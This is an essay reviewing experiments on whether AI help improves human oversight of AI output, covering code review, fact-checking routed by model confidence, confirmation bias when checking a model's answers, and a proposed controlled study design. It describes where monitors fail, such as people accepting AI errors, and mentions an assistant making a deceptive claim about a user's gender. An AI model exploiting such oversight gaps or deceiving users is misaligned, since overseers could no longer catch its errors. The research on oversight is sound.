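A developer given the perfect review could have accepted it and finished in a few minutes if they had known it was perfect. The participants could not have known that after one session with an unfamiliar tool. Better comments remove little of the work for a reviewer who has to check everything. They save a lot of time only if the reviewer has good reason to trust them and stop searching.

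A perfect review didn't noticeably raise confidence either. Developers reported about twice as many of the planted flaws with it as without help, but they rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 without help, so confidence was evidently a poor guide to how complete a review was. The regression estimates the effect on confidence at 0.18 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.24 to 0.60, so a rise of a full point is very unlikely.

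### What 24 reviews per condition can rule out

Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered, meaning too small to detect real effects reliably. For the planted flaws, they used a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor changes the odds of finding a flaw. It took account of the program, the type of flaw and the developer's experience. The coefficient for GPT-4's help was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351, so the 95% interval for the change in odds is

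$$e^{-0.004 \pm 1.96 \times 0.351} \approx 0.50 \text{ to } 1.98.$$

Suppose unassisted developers find a particular flaw half the time. With GPT-4's review, the rate could be from 33% to 66%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a loss of 17 percentage points or a gain of 16, which is almost as large as the 18-point gain for planted flaws in OpenAI's summarization study. The true range is probably wider, because the regression counts each flaw separately even though several belong to the same review.

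The evidence on time is even weaker. The researchers dropped 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors, leaving about 20 per condition. Regressions found no significant effect of either kind of help on total time, inspection time or writing time. With groups of that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If the times had a standard deviation of 25 minutes, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would be about 22 minutes, more than half the length of an average manual review.

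On the same assumption, the 95% interval for the 15 extra minutes with the perfect review would run from roughly zero to half an hour. A large time saving would be unlikely, but the study wouldn't establish that help slows people down.

### Measured time and perceived time in real projects

Developers often describe AI review as faster than the recorded times suggest. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, had ten people at a Swedish software company review two real pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues check before adding them to a project. For one, an AI review appeared at the start. For the other, the AI answered only when asked, a design meant to avoid the narrowing that Tufano and colleagues had found. Participants generally preferred to have the review at the start and valued it because they felt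 it helped them understand the changes faster and review them more thoroughly. All of them had AI help, and the researchers were studying impressions, so the results can't show whether the AI made reviews faster or better.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may have been the most likely to use AI.

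*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial that Meta ran in late 2024. After a reviewer commented on some code, an AI proposed a fix. When reviewers could see these fixes, they spent 5.5% longer looking at the change. Engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's code before approving anything. When Meta collapsed the fixes so that reviewers saw them only on request, the extra time disappeared. This trial provides stronger evidence than the 2024 experiment does that AI output can create checking work, although the AI was proposing fixes rather than pointing out flaws.

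Other measurements favour AI. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average pull request review by 23%. As with Lijo's two analysts, though, the time saved doesn't measure how many errors reviewers missed.

### What review agents of 2026 find alone

The GPT-4 condition no longer tests the best available help. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later identified. The agents could search the whole project and run its code, and nobody told them there was a bug. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of cases. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, did so in 47.7%. The researchers date the improvement to the five months from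 February to July 2026.

The original review missed some of these bugs, which were discovered only after the change was merged. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs, which suggests that current agents could show human reviewers many flaws they would otherwise miss. But the benchmark has no second-reviewer control, so some of this result may come from reviewing the code a second time rather than from using an AI.

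The agents did considerably worse on 800 changes from one company's private code, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. They also did poorly on large changes and on bugs caused by distant parts of the code. Most of these difficulties did not arise in Tufano and colleagues' programs, which were short and self-contained.

The benchmark score measures recall, not precision, so an agent that found every bug could still make false comments, whereas the perfect review contained none.

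### What nobody has tested with newer models

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the central comparison with a newer model by giving developers code with known flaws and randomly assigning who sees an AI review. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) lists comparisons of human-only, AI-only and combined review as needed research. Buyakofu, Singh and Bacchelli have recruited programmers for an experiment on reviewing Java code with a built-in AI that participants can use as they like, but no results appear to be available.

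The closest recent experiment is *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). Its 385 participants each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, which could be right or wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labelling a revision as AI-written or human-written had no statistically supported effect. The experiment tests whether reviewers can reject bad help, which the perfect review could not test. It had no unassisted control, because every participant saw a proposed revision.

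The lack of a label effect is also a reason for caution about surveys. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that 64.9% of 239 practitioners answering a questionnaire said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. That distrust may be real without changing what people accept when they review a specific piece of code.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that deliberately narrows reviewers' attention by ranking the parts of a change most in need of human scrutiny and showing only the top few. It prioritises correctness, security and performance, because Meta's earlier AI reviewer had commented too much on style. This could correct the bias towards minor issues that Tufano and colleagues found with GPT-4. The researchers compared the ranking with problems that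 human reviewers had raised in the past. They also report no defects traced to changes that developers reviewed themselves with the system. Neither result shows whether reviewers now overlook more flaws in the parts the system leaves out.

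## Fact-checkers with nine kinds of AI help and an unassisted group run at the same time

The perfect review in Tufano and colleagues' experiment contained no mistakes, so it could not show how people respond to incorrect help. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this in a study published in October 2025 and later revised. Participants judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. Nine groups saw different parts of another model's fact-check, while a tenth group working at the same time saw none of it.

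The test set had 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. One sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label. A judgement counted as "correct" if it matched this label, though the fact-checkers could also make mistakes.

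The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web and picked out word-for-word quotes as evidence. It then explained whether the evidence supported each claim and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. An explanation of why a claim was false worked as a critique, unlike the quotes alone, which left readers to notice any conflict themselves.

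The participants were crowd workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. All of them could look things up online, whether or not they had AI help.

### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Unassisted participants were right on 75.1%, and the majority verdict from about five of their ratings per sentence was right on 80.6%. Replacing the AI with people would therefore have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues instead sent people only the sentences on which the AI was least certain.

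To measure certainty, they ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the confidence score. If $n_A$ outputs call the sentence accurate and $n_I$ call it inaccurate, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{\max(n_A, n_I)}{n_A + n_I}.$$

The confidence is always between 0.5 and 1. If the AI produces 33 usable outputs that split 20 to 13, the confidence is 0.61. If they split 21 to 12, it is 0.64. The researchers set the threshold at 0.62, so people would decide the sentence in the first case and the AI in the second.

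People decided 280 sentences under this rule. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, while the majority of unassisted participants was right on 71.3%. The gain over the whole set was

$$\frac{280}{1918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 1.6 \text{ percentage points},$$

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. This combination of people and AI did better than either alone, whereas CriticGPT's human-model team had beaten the critic only on false claims and nitpicks.

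The rule produced about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers recruited participants for 800 hours to collect roughly 10,200 ratings, or just under five minutes per rating including the tutorial. At that rate, five ratings for each of the 280 sentences take about 110 hours, or nearly four hours of work per additional correct verdict. The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which tends to inflate it. They list this as a key limitation.

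Routing by confidence works only if confidence tracks accuracy. It did here, where the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold. Studies with newer models have had less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to only 69.3%, which their study could not distinguish from chance. Only 8.9% of the questions were ones that most participants got right and the model got wrong. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

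Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement but could not exploit it. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of their questions, and always choosing correctly between Sonnet and the human majority would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and sources of answers. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

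A model can give the same wrong answer every time. On each of 39 unsafe household tasks that a robot should have refused, all five of Sonnet's sampled answers were wrong, while the human majority was right. A rule that sends people only the questions on which the model's answers differ will miss these tasks.

### Ten groups at the same time

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI's help made people more accurate on the uncertain sentences. They ran ten groups at the same time, with no participant in more than one. They spread participants from the initial round evenly across the groups.

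They collected new unassisted ratings instead of reusing the ones from that round, because accuracy may vary with the time of day or week and participants may improve with practice.

Each group rated sentences drawn from the 611 on which the AI's confidence was 0.75 or lower. The main analysis covers the 280 sentences on which it was 0.62 or lower. The table gives the accuracy of individual participants, not that of majority verdicts. "Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

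| What participants saw | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3%, higher | 79.3%, higher | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
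| Evidence and reasoning | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | No clear change | Higher | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8%, no clear change | 86%, higher | About 45% (calculated), lower |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84%, higher | Lower |
| Two full fact-checks with opposite verdicts | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

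Only the group with search results and quoted evidence did significantly better overall than the unassisted group, at 73.3%. The researchers' chart gives 69.3% for the unassisted group, but their statistical tests use 67.3%, which matches the split results in the table. The gain was therefore about six points rather than four.

The evidence for this gain is moderate. Its p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group. If none of them had an effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be $1 - 0.977^9 \approx 0.19$. The comparisons share a control group, so 0.19 is only a rough estimate, but a single result of this strength needs to be replicated.

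### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

Participants who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts scored 69.8%, about two and a half points above the unassisted group. The average difference was small because the help had two large effects that almost cancelled out.

The AI's verdict was right on about 169 of the 280 sentences and wrong on 111. At the average rates, an unassisted participant who rated all 280 would judge about 121 correctly where the AI was right and 68 where it was wrong, or 189. A participant who saw the reasoning and verdicts would judge about 145 and 50 correctly, or 195, which is 24 more than the unassisted participant where the AI was right and 18 fewer where it was wrong. A participant who saw only the quoted evidence would judge about 134 and 71 correctly, or 205.

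The average also depends on how often the AI is right. Let $\Delta q_1$ be the change in human accuracy where the AI is right and $\Delta q_0$ the change where it is wrong. The overall change is

$$\Delta q_1 \Pr(A=1) + \Delta q_0 \Pr(A=0).$$

For the reasoning and verdicts, $\Delta q_1$ is about +15 points and $\Delta q_0$ about −16. With those effects, the help raises average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right on 87.7% of the full set, so people would gain about 11 points there if the effects stayed the same. An experiment on the full set would make the help look very successful, even though it led people to accept many of the AI's mistakes. They would still score about 86%, slightly below the AI alone.

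For oversight, the sentences the AI misjudges matter most, because people need to correct those. When the AI is right, using its verdicts directly gives the same result as having people agree with it.

Interpreting results split by whether the AI was right also requires an unassisted group. Participants with quoted evidence scored 79.3% on sentences the AI got right and 64.0% on those it got wrong. Unassisted participants also did worse on the sentences the AI got wrong, by about ten points, because those sentences were harder. They scored 61.5% on them, so the quoted evidence did no measurable harm. Without that baseline, the drop from 79.3% to 64.0% could be mistaken for a sign that the evidence misled participants.

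The groups with two opposing fact-checks or only search results showed no over-reliance either, but they gained nothing where the AI was right. They may have ignored the help. The opposing fact-checks were also about twice as long as anything the other groups saw, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence without its conclusions. The results support this, but the boundary between harmful and harmless help is less sharp than the table suggests. Where the AI was wrong, every group that saw a verdict or the reasoning scored lower than the unassisted group, but at least one result narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of what each group saw. A fact-check can quote sound evidence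 and still draw the wrong conclusion, so the evidence group may have seen less misleading material than the others.

In a further test, the researchers offered to double participants' hourly pay if they were right on at least 80% of their ratings. With this bonus, unassisted participants were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, up from 61.4% without it. Participants who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted ones. This comparison is slightly weaker because the assisted groups with a bonus worked a week after the unassisted one.

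Newer models have produced similar results. Shi and colleagues gave some participants three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short reason. They hid the model's confidence and put the answers in random order to discourage people from simply accepting its top answer. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, the human majority's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini instead split each question into smaller ones and filled in many of the answers, accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

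In one case, an assistant answered a question about eating disorders in a way that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted participants correctly called this deceptive. Sonnet's suggestions included the correct answer, but two of the three assisted participants answered incorrectly.

Xu and colleagues found less harm when they showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. It rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically uncertain 5.3 points where it was wrong. They interpret this as over-reliance. But where the model was wrong, people with its help did no worse than the unassisted group, so the result shows that the help did little to expose the model's errors, not that it caused people to make new ones.

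### Equal numbers of ratings, not equal time

Participants in the DeepMind study worked in one-hour sessions, within which they could spend as long as they liked on a sentence. They could do two sessions in the initial round and three in the ten-group round. To keep fast workers from dominating the results, Jain and colleagues counted only each person's first 28 or 42 ratings, which would fit 14 ratings per session.

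A limit on the number of ratings does not equalise the time spent on each sentence. Suppose unassisted participants spend four minutes on a sentence, while participants with quoted evidence spend two minutes reading the quotes and another four doing their own search. Each group could supply 28 ratings, but the evidence group would spend 50% longer on each sentence.

The opposite is just as possible, because a good quote can spare a fact-checker a search. The researchers chart the average time per sentence for each group but did not hold it constant, so the unassisted group is not a time-matched control. The six-point gain is best read as the effect of offering the evidence, including any part that came from a change in how long people worked.

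Shi and colleagues found that large increases in completion time with a model's help did not consistently come with better accuracy. In one example, participants had to choose the reply that a user had preferred. Three people without help chose correctly in 27 to 80 seconds. Three others worked through Gemini's list of smaller questions, whose suggested answers all favoured the wrong reply. They took 57 to 347 seconds, and all three chose it.

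The DeepMind results also allow a rough comparison of labour. On the 280 uncertain sentences, a single participant with quoted evidence was right 73.3% of the time, while the majority of about five unassisted participants in the initial round was right 71.3% of the time. The evidence appears to have saved a great deal of work, unless each assisted rating took about five times as long as an unassisted one. But the ratings come from different rounds, and participants' skill changed.

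### The unassisted group improved

The ten-group round did not produce enough ratings per sentence for reliable majority verdicts. Jain and colleagues therefore collected more ratings from participants shown quoted evidence, and opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before. When these assisted participants decided the uncertain sentences by majority and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unassisted participants from the initial round decided the uncertain sentences.

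The difference of about 38 sentences may not be due to the evidence. The assisted participants could include people who had already practised the task, and the unassisted ratings were collected earlier. The researchers acknowledge that practice may partly explain the high accuracy.

A later round with a new unassisted group shows how much the timing of the control can matter. Unassisted accuracy rose to 82.7%, from 75.1% for individuals and 80.6% for majority verdicts in the initial round. Larger panels cannot explain the rise, because the later round had only about 3.6 ratings per sentence, compared with more than five in the initial round.

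Quoted evidence no longer gave a significant benefit. When people decided every sentence on which the AI's confidence was at most 0.70, the combined system reached 90.7% with the evidence and 90.4% without it. The two-point advantage shrank to 0.3 points, or about six sentences. Routing still helped, since both figures are about three points above the AI alone.

Showing people everything, including the verdicts and confidence scores, now made them less accurate on the uncertain sentences. They were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the unassisted group in the same round. If the researchers had used the unassisted group from the ten-group round instead, which scored 67.3%, they would have reported a gain of almost three points rather than a loss of about four.

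Jain and colleagues think that participants needed the evidence less because they had become more skilled. That is plausible, but the more capable participants may also have been more likely to return. Or the evidence may never have helped as much as the ten-group round suggested, since that result was only moderately strong. The later round cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test whether practice removes the benefit by randomly assigning new and experienced participants to work with or without the evidence during the same week.

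The assisted and unassisted groups must therefore work at the same time, and people should be assigned to them at random. Running the groups in the same period is not enough by itself. Shi and colleagues collected their assisted and unassisted ratings within one month in 2026, but they did so in separate studies and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so they describe the differences between the groups as observational.

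The researchers also nearly used an outdated control by accident. Their database counted older, unlabeled ratings as unassisted, so on one set of factual questions the unassisted group had about 7.3 ratings per question, while the assisted groups had about 3.2. Larger panels usually vote more accurately, so this made the unassisted group look better than it was, enough to reverse the apparent effect of the help. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers from participants with Gemini's help, who had typed theirs into a form that guided the format. That error accounted for most of the help's apparent advantage on that dataset. The researchers removed the old ratings and recovered the discarded answers before calculating their final results.

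## When both groups can do their own research: a model's advice on checking its own answers

The unassisted fact-checkers in the DeepMind study could search the web but saw no AI output. In the main experiment of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia et al., AAAI 2026), everyone, including the control group, saw a model's full answer to a question and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The experiment tested whether people judged the answer better when the same model also advised them on how to check it.

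### Forty-eight questions, with or without advice

The 106 participants were UK freelancers who had completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Experts helped write or adapt the questions so that pasting one into a search engine wouldn't turn up the answer. GPT-4 answered 36 correctly and 12 incorrectly. The researchers told participants only that it was right most of the time, but not always.

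One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The two differed in a single word, and GPT-4 chose the one with "klaku", explaining that "krixa" in the other meant "scream". The control group saw this answer, and the guided group also saw six questions to research, each with a priority. The first was what "klaku" means exactly, and the last was whether any idioms could affect the translation. Such advice suggests where to look for a flaw without saying that the answer has one, so it is not a critique.

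Participants set a slider to show how likely they thought each option was. They did this before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it along with any advice, and after their research. They recorded their screens and were not allowed to use chatbots. They earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. The researchers ran the experiment in two waves, and the 39 people in the second also earned $15 for each correct answer.

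Both groups had the same 20-minute target, so the comparison is close to time-matched. But in the first wave, participants started the timer before reading the question, so reading the advice took up some of the guided group's research time. In the second wave, they started it after reading. They could also continue past 20 minutes, though few did.

### No gain from the advice

The table combines the results from both waves. The last two columns are calculated from the average log-odds that participants gave the correct option, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The ten people in the search-only group never saw GPT-4's answers and were not part of the randomised experiment.

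| | Accuracy (standard deviation) | Probability given to the correct option at first | After research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – | – |
| Search only | 73% (12) | – | – |
| GPT-4's answer and search | 74% (4) | about 54% | about 79% |
| GPT-4's answer, its advice and search | 73% (6) | about 54% | about 76% |

The advice made no significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.19). The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions in 48. The 95% interval for the effect, calculated from the standard deviations, runs from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about one, so the advice is unlikely to have a useful benefit on these questions.

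Some results suggest that the advice did slight harm. In the first wave, the guided group was less accurate than the group without the advice (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second it scored 75% against 74%. The timer and the lack of a bonus may have contributed to the first result, but the difference between the waves could also be chance. In a regression on both waves together, the guided group's probabilities improved slightly less. The advice made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when that answer was right, and made no difference when it was wrong.

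The advice was mediocre. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, and only 55% of those it had marked as high priority. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of what good advice could do.

### Why this control is hard to beat

Before seeing GPT-4's answer, participants did only slightly better than guessing. Comparing the guided group's 73% with those first guesses would have shown a gain of around 20 points and made the advice look very successful. But the control group made the same gain without the advice.

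When the control group has no tools, an assistant gets credit even for facts that reviewers could have looked up. Letting the control group search limits that credit to what people wouldn't have found or thought of themselves, and it is closer to how reviewers work. The contractors in the CriticGPT study could run programs and read manuals, and few professionals would judge a legal or medical claim from memory.

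The search-only group, which had no help from GPT-4, was about as accurate as people who had seen the model's answers. Two of its members got 90% and 88% of the questions right, more than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others got only 50% and 58%. Seeing the same answers may have made people's scores more alike by helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best. But the search-only group had ten people, so its average could easily be nine points too high or too low, and this is only a possibility worth testing.

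### More confidence in wrong answers

In both groups, people on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research gave them some information about whether the answer was correct.

Participants' notes suggest how this happened. Many treated finding no evidence against the answer as support for it. One participant followed the advice on a medical question, found nothing that contradicted GPT-4's answer, and wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

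This reasoning is sound only to the extent that the research would have exposed a mistake. Suppose a reviewer starts out 75% confident in every answer, and the research turns up a decisive contradiction for one wrong answer in five and never for a right one. If the reviewer finds no contradiction, confidence should rise to

$$\frac{0.75}{0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.8} \approx 0.79.$$

That is a small increase. Average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to 63%, because it drops to zero for the fifth that the reviewer catches and rises to 79% for the rest. But the participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose. They probably overestimated their chance of finding a mistake or, as Recchia and colleagues suggest, took support for any part of an answer as support for its conclusion.

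Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The experiment doesn't fully establish that seeing GPT-4's answer first was the cause, because no randomised group did the same research without seeing it. Web searches alone may have misled non-experts on these 12 questions, as can happen without any AI. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues report five experiments in which they found that searching online to check misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. But in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after an internet search, with the average rating of the content falling from 2.2 to 1.9.

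Confidence can also rise without any research. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who received output from only one model became more confident but no more accurate.

As a remedy, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only if it passes specific checks. For each application, it requires figures for how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry out the check incorrectly. Nobody knows either figure for an open-ended web search. Having an AI judge do the checking may not solve the problem because, according to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a false claim from an earlier screening can change the judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. Suppressing the influence of earlier claims can also remove helpful corrections.

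### How a team can beat both its members without checking anything

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had much more encouraging results. People answered questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, by chatting with a language model in any way they liked. Individuals scored 57.2% unaided and 75.4% with the model. The model alone scored 57.2% when asked directly and only 65.6% with better prompting. This was complementary performance by a wide margin, and the researchers thought that cross-examining the model had helped.

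The unaided participants could not search the web. The results also exclude one person who scored 84% unaided, better than the model, because the experiment was meant for people who lacked knowledge the model had. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that excluding such people makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that people sent more messages on questions they got wrong (5.6 on average) than on those they got right (4.5), and did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants may have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

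Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows the answers to 40 and guesses on the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a score of 55. The model gets 60% of both kinds right, which is 24 of the 40 and 36 of the 60, for a score of 60. A person who follows the rule keeps their own answers to the 40 they know and takes the model's answers to the other 60, scoring 40 + 36 = 76. That is 21 points more than the person alone and 16 more than the model alone, without the person checking any of the model's claims.

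Now suppose a better model gets 38 of the 40 familiar questions right but still only 36 of the other 60. Alone it scores 74, and the team still scores 76. The advantage over the model has shrunk from 16 points to two, and the 24 errors on unfamiliar questions remain in both cases. In general, if the person knows a share $k$ of the answers, and the model's accuracy is $a$ on those questions and $b$ on the rest, the team's advantage over the model is

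$$\big[k + (1-k)b\big] - \big[ka + (1-k)b\big] = k(1-a).$$

The model's accuracy on questions unfamiliar to the person cancels out, so the advantage depends only on the model's mistakes about things the person already knows. It disappears as the model learns those things. Scalable oversight is mainly concerned with the model's mistakes about things the person doesn't know.

The rule fits the published MMLU result remarkably well. If people who don't know an answer guess at random, an unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was equally accurate on the rest, the rule predicts

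$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76,$$

compared with the 75.4% that Bowman and colleagues observed. This shows that the gain could have arisen without any checking, but not that it did. The questions people didn't know were probably harder for the model too, and if it got only half of them right, the prediction would fall to about 72% and leave a few points for cross-examination to explain. The link between long conversations and wrong answers is only a correlation. People probably asked more about hard questions, which they would have been more likely to get wrong anyway.

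The rule explains less of the result on the other task, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story. Individuals scored 48.6% unaided and 76.8% with the model, and the model alone scored 59.2%. The same calculation predicts 72%. Recchia and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. Participants reported that they asked the model for a quotation and then looked it up in the story, which takes seconds.

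### Simple deference as the score to beat

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues made the rule much less useful by choosing questions whose answers most people wouldn't know. They had 192 people answer four two-option questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5, without searching the web. Participants scored 55% before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have done better by copying GPT-3.5's answers, which were right on 75% of the questions.

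Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73%, which was not significantly below the model's 75%. The others scored 69%, which was significantly lower. An unplanned analysis found that the arguments helped on questions the model got wrong. The researchers also read the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people noticed contradictions in its replies, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or did both. Looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong.

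A study should therefore compare its reviewers both with unassisted people and with deference, meaning always accepting the model's answer. For questions with a definite answer, the model-alone condition already gives the score for deference. In the main experiment, each participant spent about 16 hours on research, and neither group did better on average than GPT-4 alone.

Debate between models can fail this test even when it helps people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate reached at most 65.3% accuracy, when several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence. Five commercial models scored between 85% and 93% on such questions before reading any debate, so someone who only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask one of those models.

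Deference never corrects an error, so it is not a form of oversight. A method that only matches deference overall may therefore be worthwhile if it catches serious mistakes while introducing some minor ones.

Deferring to the model is a demanding standard only if the model gives the answer it considers best. In many oversight experiments, the baseline is a single model that must argue for a randomly chosen side, so copying its answer is right half the time and easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues recommend a baseline called open consultancy, in which the model chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues likewise avoided making the model in their single-model baseline argue for falsehoods.

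Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges given open consultancy by a leading model. Carro and colleagues' later experiment is not such a test, because its single model argued for an assigned side.

The evidence from Recchia and colleagues' own experiments is narrow. Each experiment used one OpenAI model from 2023, two-option questions and reviewers who were mostly not experts in the subject. The experiments tested only simple kinds of help, not multi-round debates. Recchia and colleagues expect that confirmation bias may be weaker when reviewers are experts or the answers are easier to evaluate. They write that the null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

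## A study design that separates real help from extra time and false alarms

Each experiment described so far lacks at least one control that another has, and none used a placebo. A single study could combine all the controls.

Suppose researchers want to test one critic of summaries. They collect 66 long texts, each with a summary that experts have judged sound, and make a second version of each summary by planting one serious flaw in it. Each reviewer gets 12 summaries of different texts, six sound and six flawed, in random order. The reviewer accepts or rejects each summary and gives a reason for every rejection.

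The researchers randomly assign reviewers to four groups, which all work during the same weeks. The unassisted group gets 15 minutes per summary. The assisted group gets the same 15 minutes, including time spent reading the critic's comments. A second unassisted group gets 30 minutes, because the search model discussed earlier suggests that unassisted reviewers would need nearly twice as long to match assisted ones. The placebo group gets 15 minutes and sees comments that look like the critic's but contain no useful information. Nobody can move on before the time is up, so reviewers gain nothing by hurrying, though they may still not use the time well.

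The researchers also evaluate the critic alone. They need a rule for turning its comments into a verdict, since a critic that always reports a flaw would reject every summary. For example, they could reject a summary only if the critic gives a comment a score above a cut-off, which they choose using other summaries before the study begins.

The table shows one possible outcome. The 27% and 45% are the rates at which reviewers found planted flaws in OpenAI's study of summaries, and the other rates are invented.

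| Condition | Flawed summaries rejected | Sound summaries rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, 15 minutes | 27% | 5% | 22 |
| Assisted, 15 minutes | 45% | 5% | 40 |
| Unassisted, 30 minutes | 36% | 6% | 30 |
| Placebo, 15 minutes | 31% | 13% | 18 |
| Critic alone | 60% | 40% | 20 |

Here the critic helped reviewers reject more of the flawed summaries without rejecting more of the sound ones. Giving unassisted reviewers twice as much time produced only about half that improvement. The placebo comments made reviewers reject more summaries of both kinds, so the benefit must have come from the content of the critic's comments. The reviewers also contributed, because the critic alone rejected 40% of the sound summaries.

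### Why half the summaries must be sound

Suppose that assisted reviewers had rejected 23% of the sound summaries instead of 5%. Out of 100 flawed and 100 sound summaries, unassisted reviewers would reject 27 flawed ones and accept 95 sound ones, making 122 correct verdicts. Assisted reviewers would reject 45 flawed ones and accept 77 sound ones, which is also 122. They would reject 18 more flawed summaries, but also 18 more sound ones. Assistance would have made reviewers more likely to reject summaries without making them more accurate overall, yet a study that used only flawed summaries would show a large improvement.

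The last column of the table measures this. It is the rate of catches minus the rate of false alarms, which medical statisticians call Youden's index:

$$J = \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{flawed}) - \Pr(\text{reject} \mid \text{sound}).$$

A perfect reviewer scores 100 points, and a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin scores zero. In the example, $J$ is 22 points with or without help.

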